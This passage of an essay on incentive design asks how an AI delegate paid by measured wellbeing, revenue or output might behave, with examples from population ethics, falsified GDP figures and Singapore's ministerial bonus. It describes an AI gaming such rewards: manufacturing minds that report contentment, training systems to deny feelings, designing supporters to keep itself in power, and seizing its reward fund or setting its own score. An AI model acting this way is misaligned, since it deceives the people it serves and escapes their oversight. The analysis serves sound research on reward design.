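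The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can rank adding people in torment above adding a larger number of people with decent lives. Greaves calls this the *Sadistic Conclusion*. Adding 100 people with decent lives at 5 would lower the island's mean to 5.6, while adding five people in torment, at −5, would lower it only to 5.67. Parfit adds that on the average view it could be best if, in future, only the best-off nation (he suggests the Norwegians) had children.

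*Critical-level* views add up how far each life is above or below a fixed level. If that level is 5, each being at 1 subtracts 4, so a delegate that adds a thousand of them loses 4,000 points. But the Sadistic Conclusion returns, because adding a thousand decent lives at 4 would subtract 1,000 points, while adding fifty lives of torment at −10 would subtract only 750. A critical level also gives a delegate paid by yearly scores a reason to remove anyone below it, as the neutral point of 4 did.

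Other philosophers say that we should make people happy but have no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty happy years. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so she has no complaint. On the simplest version of this view, only the people who will exist whatever we choose count, so the delegate gets no credit for the newcomers.

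Greaves shows where that version goes wrong. Suppose the delegate has three options: create a thousand workers and treat them well, create them and treat them badly, or not create them. Treating them badly saves the islanders a little money. Because the delegate could choose not to create the workers, they are not people who will exist anyway, so the rule ignores them and recommends treating them badly. Many supporters add an exception for lives full of suffering, but *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues that every form of the view faces some problem. Some people go further and claim that outcomes can be better or worse only for particular people. Parfit (2016) replied that, if so, a world full of suffering would be no worse than one in which everyone had a very good life.

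The table treats the islanders' scores as their wellbeing and shows the value each view gives to the island.

| View | Now | With 1,000 beings at 1 | With 1,000 beings at 9 | What the view costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 620 | 1,620 | 9,620 | The Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average | 6.2 | 1.5 | 8.7 | The Sadistic Conclusion |
| Critical level of 5 | 120 | −3,880 | 4,120 | The Sadistic Conclusion; decent lives below 5 count as losses |
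| Only those who exist anyway | 620 | 620 | 620 | Ignores how newcomers fare |

Philosophers have argued mostly about beings like those with a wellbeing of 1, and the views differ on whether adding them improves the island. But a delegate able to design minds would have no reason to stop at 1. It could create beings at 9, which improve the island on every view except the last, so averages and critical levels would do little to constrain it.

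### Servants who love their work

The most convenient beings for a delegate would be content to do whatever it wanted. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends making such beings. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can produce a person with any inborn tastes, including a robot that enjoys doing laundry as much as people enjoy a good meal. Petersen argues that making this robot would not wrong it, because it never existed without its love of laundry, and pressing another button would have produced someone else. He grants that creating a sculptor might be better, but thinks both are permissible. If it were wrong to add a good but less than ideal life, he argues, most people would have to stop having children. He would let the robot quit if it ever reasoned its way out of its tastes, but he still admits he feels that something here is "ethically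 fishy".

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, discuss a scene by the comic novelist Douglas Adams in which a talking cow recommends its own rump to diners. The cow is the diners' equal in every way that matters, yet it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the cow's makers for giving it a marvellous mind but no self-respect.

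A harder case for them is a conscious space probe whose makers gave it a passion for diving into the Sun to collect data. The mission has some value, and the probe joyfully approves of it. They compare it with a second probe that grew up slowly, met other ways of living and then chose the same dive. Only the second had a chance to want something else, and they think we owe that chance to any mind capable of reflecting on its values. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, likewise argues that designing willing servants violates their autonomy. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, calls the creation of Klara, the devoted robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity".

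Petersen has a good answer to the claim that the servant is worse off than it would otherwise have been, but Schwitzgebel and Garza don't make that claim, so most of their objection stands. Their remedy would also put at risk the pay of a delegate rewarded for wellbeing, because a mind that is free to reconsider its values might reconsider being content. The delegate would therefore prefer minds that can't reconsider their values. Unlike the islanders, who longed for the mainland before the counsellor began working on that longing and could compare the ferry with the counselling, a new mind has no earlier wants to consult.

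A wellbeing stake also fails to protect beings whose scores can't fall. If a being answers 10 whatever happens to it, the delegate loses nothing by working it without rest or deleting it when a cheaper model comes along.

### Machines that say they are content

A delegate could make software that reports contentment without feeling it, which would be easier than making contented minds. Yudkowsky worried about mannequins that looked happy, and such software would be even easier to make.

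Nobody knows whether today's AI systems have any wellbeing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good but inconclusive reasons to think some of them do, and that the uncertainty may never go away. The systems' own statements are weak evidence. Language models learn from text full of people's accounts of their feelings, so a model can produce such accounts without having any feelings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the gaming problem. Developers also train models to deny having an inner life. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which examined 115 models, objects that this teaches them to deny even preferences they demonstrably show. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sensibly concludes that we shouldn't treat statements about experience that training produced as evidence about the experience itself.

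A delegate could exploit this in two ways. It could train a million systems to answer 10 when asked about their wellbeing. If it had a million overworked systems that might be suffering, it could also train them to deny having feelings, and nobody would ask to have them counted.

Looking inside the models has given mixed results. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models with up to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect their underlying beliefs found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives contrary evidence. Suppressing internal features associated with deception sharply increased the models'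 claims of experience, and amplifying those features reduced them. Whether or not the models were sincere, someone with access to a model's internals can make it claim experience more or less often.

The reports do carry some information, however. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues in which 42 models rated from 1 to 7 how happy various conversations had made them. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the models' choices between pairs of conversations, and the agreement was closer in more capable models. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that stated preferences matched behaviour fairly well in some models, but small changes to the test altered the answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the framing alone could shift models' reports, and recommends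 scepticism towards any company that says its AI reports being content.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) set aside whether models feel anything and study *functional welfare*, welfare-like states that influence what a model does. Before accepting that a model has such a state, they would check whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. A model fine-tuned to change its functional welfare should also differ from the original even when both receive the same conversation history. A program that only prints 10 would fail these tests. But they also think developers can shape functional welfare by training, so a delegate might learn to build systems that pass. The payers would then know that the systems act as though they were content, but not whether they feel anything.

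Giving less weight to systems that may not feel anything doesn't solve the problem. If the payers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a system feels anything, they might count a thousandth of its score. A million systems that answer 9 would then add 9,000 points, more than fourteen times the islanders' 620. The delegate can make up for any fixed reduction in weight by building more systems.

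### If the newcomers really are happy

Suppose we knew that the new minds were as happy as they say. A defender of the delegate can argue that the delegate has done something wonderful, and that only prejudice could justify leaving these minds out of the count. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They warn that people once defended the oppression of many human groups with arguments much like those for human privilege. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that we would probably owe more to such beings than to human strangers, because we made them.

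This is a strong reply. An islander has no good answer to it if they would leave a conscious machine in pain because it runs on chips. But the reply is about the worth of the new minds, not about whether someone who earns money from each one should decide how many to make. A town can welcome new residents without letting the builder who profits from every house grant planning permission.

Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about people. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would soon restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to put up money for each child's support. If people could copy themselves, the law might make the copies share one vote. Since we would accept such limits for humans, applying them to digital minds needn't be prejudice. Refusing to reward the delegate for minds it creates is a milder restriction.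 The minds could still have full legal rights, and an independent body could decide how many more to create.

A delegate paid by total measured wellbeing would also reject bargains that nearly everyone else would like. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% to humans. The second option is almost as good by the total view, and it could be very good for humans because digital minds might make the world much richer. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy. But if spending on digital minds always raised the total more than spending on humans, the delegate would have no reason to leave humans even 0.01%.

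Humans would also find it hard to enforce the bargain once the new minds outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of the new minds want to uphold it. They answer worries about designing what minds want by saying that programmers have to give them some wants anyway. That seems fair if the designers have no stake in the result, but a delegate in charge of the design could make minds that wanted to keep it in power and raise its pay. With enough computers, it could create supporters rather than drive out opponents, as Curley had to do in Boston to improve his share of the vote.

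### Counting only the people alive at the start

The payers could refuse to count anyone who joins later. If the delegate's pay depends only on the wellbeing of the hundred original islanders, the delegate gains nothing directly from admitting cheerful immigrants, selecting embryos for cheerfulness or creating contented software. This would work fairly well for a decade or two.

But a closed roster shrinks as its members die. If the islanders' ages are spread evenly between 0 and 80 and everyone lives to 80, then 75 of the 100 remain after twenty years, 50 after forty and none after eighty. An improvement worth a point to everyone on the roster adds 100 to the total at first but only 50 after forty years. By the end, the delegate is in the position of Olson's king when he expects to lose his throne. Paying by the survivors' mean preserves the incentive for longer, but the delegate eventually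 has reason to devote the whole government to the comfort of a few very old people. Under either measure, the delegate has little reason to help children born after the roster closed.

The payers also can't fix the rule by counting later people who would have been born whatever the delegate did, because soon there will be no such people. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Even a new ferry timetable changes who meets whom, and when. After a few generations under a delegate that runs the economy, probably nobody alive would have existed without it, and the payers would have no one left to count.

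So they have to count people whose existence the delegate influenced, and try to limit what it gains by that. One way is to adapt the idea of copies that share a vote. The count could consist of a hundred equal shares, one for each original islander, and every islander's share would pass to her children, who would split it. A million new minds would then have no weight unless existing members gave them some. But a delegate that talked to childless islanders every evening might still persuade them to leave their shares to a machine that always answers 10. Children from large families would also count for less than only children.

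The measure would not protect minds without a share. The payers could fine the delegate for any misery among these minds and pay nothing for their happiness. That would remove the reward for creating them but keep a reason to treat them decently. However, the easiest way to avoid the fine might be to train them never to complain, so somebody other than the delegate would have to inspect them, with access to their training as well as their answers.

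## Whether revenue and output escape these hazards

A stake in revenue or output removes some of the temptations of a stake in wellbeing but adds others. A king who lives on taxes has no use for a million programs that only report being content, because they produce nothing he can tax. He would, however, have a strong interest in a million programs that could work.

### Faking growth

A king gains little by faking his revenue, but a minister with a stake in output is paid according to a reported growth rate, which can be faked just as a satisfaction score can.

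Economists can estimate how much governments exaggerate growth by comparing official figures with satellite images of lights at night, because places generally get brighter as they get richer. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) made this comparison for GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a country growing at 2% would report 2.7%. Over twenty years, that country would report total growth of 70% when its economy had really grown by 49%.

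The comparison would mislead if autocracies produced more for each unit of light. But the gap remained after Martinez accounted for differences in economic structure, cities, electrification and the quality of statistics offices. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), found a wider gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid, when looking poor no longer brought in money. It is hard to see why real output per unit of light would rise at those times.

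About a quarter of the growth that autocracies report is then invented. In the simple model of a distorted measure, a share that size would mean that faking growth is nearly three times as hard as producing it. Officials who won't fake the figures can be severely punished. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the Soviet Union executed the people in charge of its 1937 census because the findings were unsatisfactory.

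Elected governments may exaggerate too. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues made a similar comparison for democracies and found that an overstatement of about 1% came before a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the government. This is only an association, but it suggests that a government can gain from a good growth figure even without a bonus for it. Outsiders can compare growth figures with satellite images, but they have no such images of life satisfaction.

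### People who cost more than they pay

A ruler with a stake in revenue values each person at the taxes she pays minus what he spends on her. A miserable miner who pays £8,000 a year and costs £3,000 is worth £5,000 a year to him. A cheerful pensioner who pays £1,000 and costs £12,000 loses him £11,000 a year, so he gains if she leaves. A delegate paid by average wellbeing would instead want the miner to leave and the pensioner to stay.

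After the famine of the 1840s, Irish landlords could save money by removing poor people from their estates. Some 3,000 people from Lord Lansdowne's estate in Kerry depended on poor relief, which landowners had to help fund by law. His agent, William Steuart Trench, calculated that shipping them to America would cost less than supporting them in the workhouse for one year, and Lansdowne paid for thousands of passages. Many landed in New York with nothing, though some later did well. Lansdowne was not a ruler, but he lived on what he could collect from people, and these people cost him more than they paid.

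Lansdowne would have gained much less from their departure if the law had let him leave them to starve at home. A selfish king who spends nothing on the old and the sick has little reason to expel them. The incentive to get rid of people is strongest when the ruler is already required to support them.

Rulers have also competed for people who pay more in tax than they cost the state. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, and within weeks Frederick William of Brandenburg invited the fleeing Protestants to settle in his thinly populated lands, with several years free of tax. About 20,000 came. They found safety and he gained skilled workers, so his stake in revenue benefited both. But Louis also had a stake in revenue, and he still drove out some of his most productive subjects.

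A revenue stake can also turn a ruler against people who work hard and pay their way. In the early nineteenth century the Countess of Sutherland and her husband owned most of the county of Sutherland in northern Scotland. Their agents moved thousands of tenants from the inland glens to small plots on the coast and let the land to sheep farmers, who paid higher rents than the tenants had.

In one respect, a revenue stake creates a stronger temptation to replace people than an average wellbeing stake does. Satisfaction scores stop at 10, so an islander who scores 7 is at most 3 points behind any newcomer, but there is no limit on how much more a newcomer or a machine might produce than the islander does.

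Pay tied to output rewards different changes to the population depending on whether output is measured in total or per head. When the British business secretary, Peter Kyle, reportedly suggested linking the pay of members of parliament to GDP, The Spectator Australia's *GDP per capita is the fairest way to decide pay rises* (2026) objected that a government can raise total GDP just by letting more people into the country. The article proposes using GDP per head instead, and calculates that members would earn about £82,000 rather than £94,000 if their pay had followed that figure since 2010.

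Paying a minister by output per head instead of total output would remove the incentive to add people who produce less than the average, but it would create an incentive to get rid of them. Suppose a country has 60 workers who each produce £50,000 a year, and 40 children and pensioners. Total output is £3 million, or £30,000 per head. Ten newcomers who each produce £20,000 would raise the total to £3.2 million but lower output per head to about £29,100. If ten pensioners left instead, the total would stay the same and output per head would rise to about £33,300. The minister would therefore gain from their departure, just as a delegate paid by average wellbeing would gain if miserable people left.

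### Wants that bring in money

Rulers with a stake in revenue also have reason to change what people want, or at least what they do, because they can't tax leisure. In 1894 the Cape Colony, under Cecil Rhodes, imposed a tax of ten shillings a year on African men in the Glen Grey district unless they had spent three months working for wages outside it. Rhodes openly presented the tax as a way to make them work. Stalin pursued the same purpose by the opposite method, keeping the tax on extra work low.

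Addiction can be even more profitable. In the nineteenth century the British colonial government of Singapore often drew around half its revenue from opium, by leasing out the right to sell it. Unlike Parfit's imaginary drug, which was free and did no harm as long as supplies lasted, opium ruined many of its users, and their daily cravings brought the government money.

Paying a delegate by output also rewards a less obvious change, the replacement of unpaid care with paid care. If a father stays at home with his daughter, GDP does not count his care. If he takes a job at £30,000 and pays a childminder £15,000, GDP rises by about £45,000, even though the girl was already being looked after. The family may be better off, especially if he wanted the job, but GDP rises by the same amount if he hated leaving her. Tying the delegate's pay to wellbeing would give the delegate a reason to consider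 whether he minds, but also a reason to persuade him that he doesn't, if that were easier.

| Route | Revenue | Output statistics | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | Little gain, because false entries buy nothing | Pays to inflate the figures | Pays to coach or frighten people | Pays to coach or frighten people |
| Changed wants | Pays to make people want taxable work and goods | Pays to make people want paid work and bought goods | Pays to make people content with less | Pays to make people content with less |
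| Exclusion | Pays to lose people who cost more than they pay | Averages and medians pay for losing low earners; total GDP does not | Pays to lose anyone below the mean | Pays only to lose people below the zero point |
| Addition | Pays to gain anyone who pays more than they cost | Total GDP pays for any producer; averages pay only for good ones | Pays to gain anyone above the mean | Pays to gain anyone above the zero point |

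### Singapore's National Bonus

Singapore's ministers have for many years had pay tied to economic output. In January 2012 a review committee recommended replacing their bonus for GDP growth with a broader National Bonus. Eugene Tan, a law professor quoted by Singapore Management University (2012), welcomed the change as a step away from a long fixation on GDP. The government backdated the new system to May 2011.

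The bonus depends equally on four indicators: the unemployment rate of citizens, the growth of the median citizen's real income, the growth of real income for citizens a fifth of the way up the income scale, and real GDP growth. According to AskGov's *What is the National Bonus?*, a minister receives three months' salary if the country meets all four targets, and the bonus can range from nothing to six months' salary. Each indicator can therefore add up to 1.5 months' salary, with 0.75 for meeting its target and nothing for falling below a minimum level.

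The government set harder targets for jobs and incomes from 1 January 2027 and an easier one for GDP growth.

| Indicator | Target until the end of 2026 | Target from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of citizens | 4% to under 4.5% | 3% to under 3.5% |
| Median real income growth | 2% to under 3% | 2.5% to under 3.5% |
| Real income growth, lower earners | 2% to under 3% | 3% to under 4% |
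| Real GDP growth | 3% to under 5% | 2% to under 4% |

The minister in charge, Chan Chun Sing, defended the lower GDP target by saying that an ageing country will grow more slowly. Growth had averaged about 2.6% over the past decade, below the old target but high enough to meet the new one. Chan later told parliament that with the tighter targets, the bonus would have been about one month lower on average over the past ten years (*Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing for Motion on Government’s response*, 2026).

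Payouts since 2011 have ranged from 0.75 to 5.6 months' pay. The Public Service Division's *2017 Review of Salaries for President, Prime Minister, Speaker, Deputy Speaker* (2017) explains that the reference salary for an entry-level minister has been S$1.1 million, which covers 20 months' pay including expected bonuses. A minister on that salary would have received about S$41,000 in the worst year and S$308,000 in the best. This is a real financial stake, though small compared with what a king takes from his country.

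Ministers could in principle earn the payment without helping anyone. Suppose five in every hundred citizens in the labour force are looking for work. If two of them stop looking, they no longer count as unemployed, and the rate falls from 5% to 3.1%, which meets the new target. Foreign workers add to GDP, but the other three indicators cover only citizens, so a foreigner who loses his job or takes a pay cut doesn't affect them.

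Medians can move in a similar way. In February 2025 the economist and opposition member of parliament Jamus Lim argued, in his speech in *Debate on Annual Budget Statement*, that Singapore's median income might be "capturing a moving target". He pointed out that the official figures cover residents, including new citizens and permanent residents, whom the government chooses partly for their economic contribution. These newcomers therefore tend to earn more, so the median can rise while the incomes of people who were already there hardly change.

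Suppose five people have incomes of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the median is 5. If two people who earn 9 join them, the median rises 20% to 6, although none of the original five has gained anything. The median would also rise to 6 if the people earning 3 and 4 left instead.

Lim was talking about residents' incomes and didn't mention the bonus. Its income indicators count only citizens, so permanent residents can't affect them until they naturalise. His evidence was that wages had grown three times as fast in the top tenth as in the middle, but high earners' pay may have risen for other reasons. There is no evidence that ministers admitted anyone to raise their own pay. Tracking the same citizens' incomes from year to year could remove the temptation to do so, much as a fixed roster would for wellbeing.

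Lim also complained that Singapore's high household incomes partly reflect couples who both work because they feel they must. If one of them would rather be at home with the children, GDP growth and tax receipts overstate how well the couple is living. A wellbeing measure might pick this up. The 2017 committee wanted an indicator of quality of life or satisfaction that was "robust, quantifiable and intuitive", but could not find one. The 2026 committee didn't have one ready either, and suggested adding a robust measure when one became available.

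The government agreed in September 2026 to explore the idea. Two days later, Chan warned parliament against setting the wrong target and encouraging the wrong behaviour. He also said that preventing a fire is a greater success than putting one out, although the public may never hear about the prevention. A bonus spread over several years would reward prevention better, but Chan asked how many years it should cover and what should happen if the government changed during that time.

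His caution seems reasonable, but the danger depends on how much of the bonus the new measure would decide. If it became a fifth indicator with equal weight, it could pay at most 1.2 months' salary, or S$72,000 for a minister on S$1.2 million. A minister would be unlikely to organise a national coaching campaign for that amount, though he might choose whichever of two survey questions produced the higher score. Such a small reward would make the measure safer, but it would also do little to change what ministers want.

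The bonus formula is public, but ministers' total pay is less so. In *Speech by Pritam Singh On Debate on Ministerial Statement (Salary Review)*, the opposition politician Singh (2026) noted that their total variable payments averaged 9.7 months' salary a year from 2013 to 2017, compared with 7 months in the reference salary. He asked the government to publish what ministers had received since then.

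### If machines do the productive work

In Olson's theory, a king treats his subjects tolerably because he lives on what they produce. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to end this dependence. They draw a comparison with countries rich in natural resources, whose governments neglect their citizens because revenue comes from the resources instead. They argue that governments and companies will likewise lose their reason to invest in ordinary people when machines do the work.

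Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's job slightly better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In their scenario, companies first stop hiring juniors, then replace people at successively higher levels, until a few firms have no human staff. They admit that this last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions and high costs could slow the whole process.

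Jan Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to work, fight and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. For instance, a state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

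Thompson is more hopeful, because comparative advantage could leave people with work even if a superintelligence were better at all of it. But that work might pay very little. If another copy of the AI can do a person's job for $10,000 a year, no employer will pay the person much more than that. A ruler who takes half gets at most about $5,000, leaving the worker to live on the rest. Drago and Laine cite the economic writer Matthew Barnett, who points out that people, unlike AI systems, need to eat, so competition from machines could push wages below what a person needs to survive. People could then still find work, but the ruler couldn't collect revenue from it for long because the workers couldn't live on their wages.

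However, money from machines doesn't by itself make people worthless to a ruler. Suppose he collects 25 from his people, and a school that costs 5 would raise this by 6. Building it leaves him 1 better off whether machines bring him nothing or 1,000. The comparison with oil states therefore holds only if he has some further reason to refuse a profit.

Fear of losing power could give the ruler a reason not to build the school. Suppose educated people are slightly more likely to overthrow him, and the school adds one percentage point to the risk. If he has only the 25 to lose, the added risk costs him about 0.25 on average, and he builds the school. If he also has 1,000 from machines, it costs him about 10, and he doesn't. The people are as productive as before, but he has much more to lose if they overthrow him.

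The other reason is that people occupy land that may yield more without them. If a valley yields 25 in taxes with farmers on it and 30 with a data centre, a ruler with a stake in revenue will evict the farmers, as the Sutherlands evicted their Highland tenants to make room for sheep.

Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the wealth. This supports Drago and Laine's proposal to strengthen democratic institutions before machines take over the work. They also want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually to give everyone an AI that serves its user. Making workers more productive gives a ruler a reason to care about them only while a person with a machine produces more than the machine alone. In Drago and Laine's own story, keeping people involved eventually makes the results worse.

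### Who pays a delegate nobody controls

A stake in measured wellbeing wouldn't depend on what people produce, since someone with no job still has a score. That is a considerable advantage if machines do most of the work. But a king collects his own taxes, while someone else has to pay a delegate for wellbeing and must be able to refuse.

Singapore can manage this because its ministers don't own the treasury and can lose an election. Even so, it had trouble setting the Prime Minister's bonus. Ministers get part of their variable pay for individual performance, which the Prime Minister judges. The 2017 review notes that nobody can assess the Prime Minister, so he instead receives a double National Bonus of up to 12 months' salary. His government also decides whether to accept the targets that an independent committee recommends. To its credit, it has just made most of them harder, though nothing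 required it to.

With a delegate that nobody controls, the size of the reward may not even matter. Suppose the islanders set aside a fund F for a delegate that makes the twenty unhappy people better off. Earning the money costs the delegate e, and simply seizing it costs k. The delegate earns it only if

F − e ≥ F − k

F appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the condition that e is no greater than k. If the ferry costs £1 million and seizing the fund would cause the delegate £200,000 worth of trouble, the delegate seizes the fund, whether it holds £5 million or £50 million. To get the ferry, the islanders have to make the fund harder to seize, because enlarging it doesn't change the delegate's choice.

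The islanders could pay in yearly instalments and stop after a theft, so that the delegate lost all the later payments. This resembles Thompson's last resort, in which people produce only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance. Stopping payment works if the delegate wants something that only the islanders can supply, but if machines supply everything, they have nothing to withhold. The wellbeing reward was meant to cover the cases where a revenue stake fails, but if people pay it out of their own work, it fails in much the same cases.

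Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm. But this works only if they own something the AI values and can't simply take.

Someone outside the delegate's reach, such as a foreign government or a rival AI, could hold the fund instead. The outsider would have to be strong enough to protect the money, honest enough to pay it out, and able to find out for itself how the islanders were doing. It would also need a reason to keep caring about them. If the delegate has something to offer the outsider, the two might find it more profitable to split the fund.

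Designers can avoid the need for a payer by building the reward into an AI's objective before they hand over power. If that objective is a recorded score, an AI that nobody controls can set its own score, which is another way of seizing the fund. If the objective is the wellbeing of actual people, the AI has no reason to forge the record. But the designers must then decide in advance what wellbeing is, whose counts and which changes of mind are legitimate, and they may be unable to correct a mistake later.
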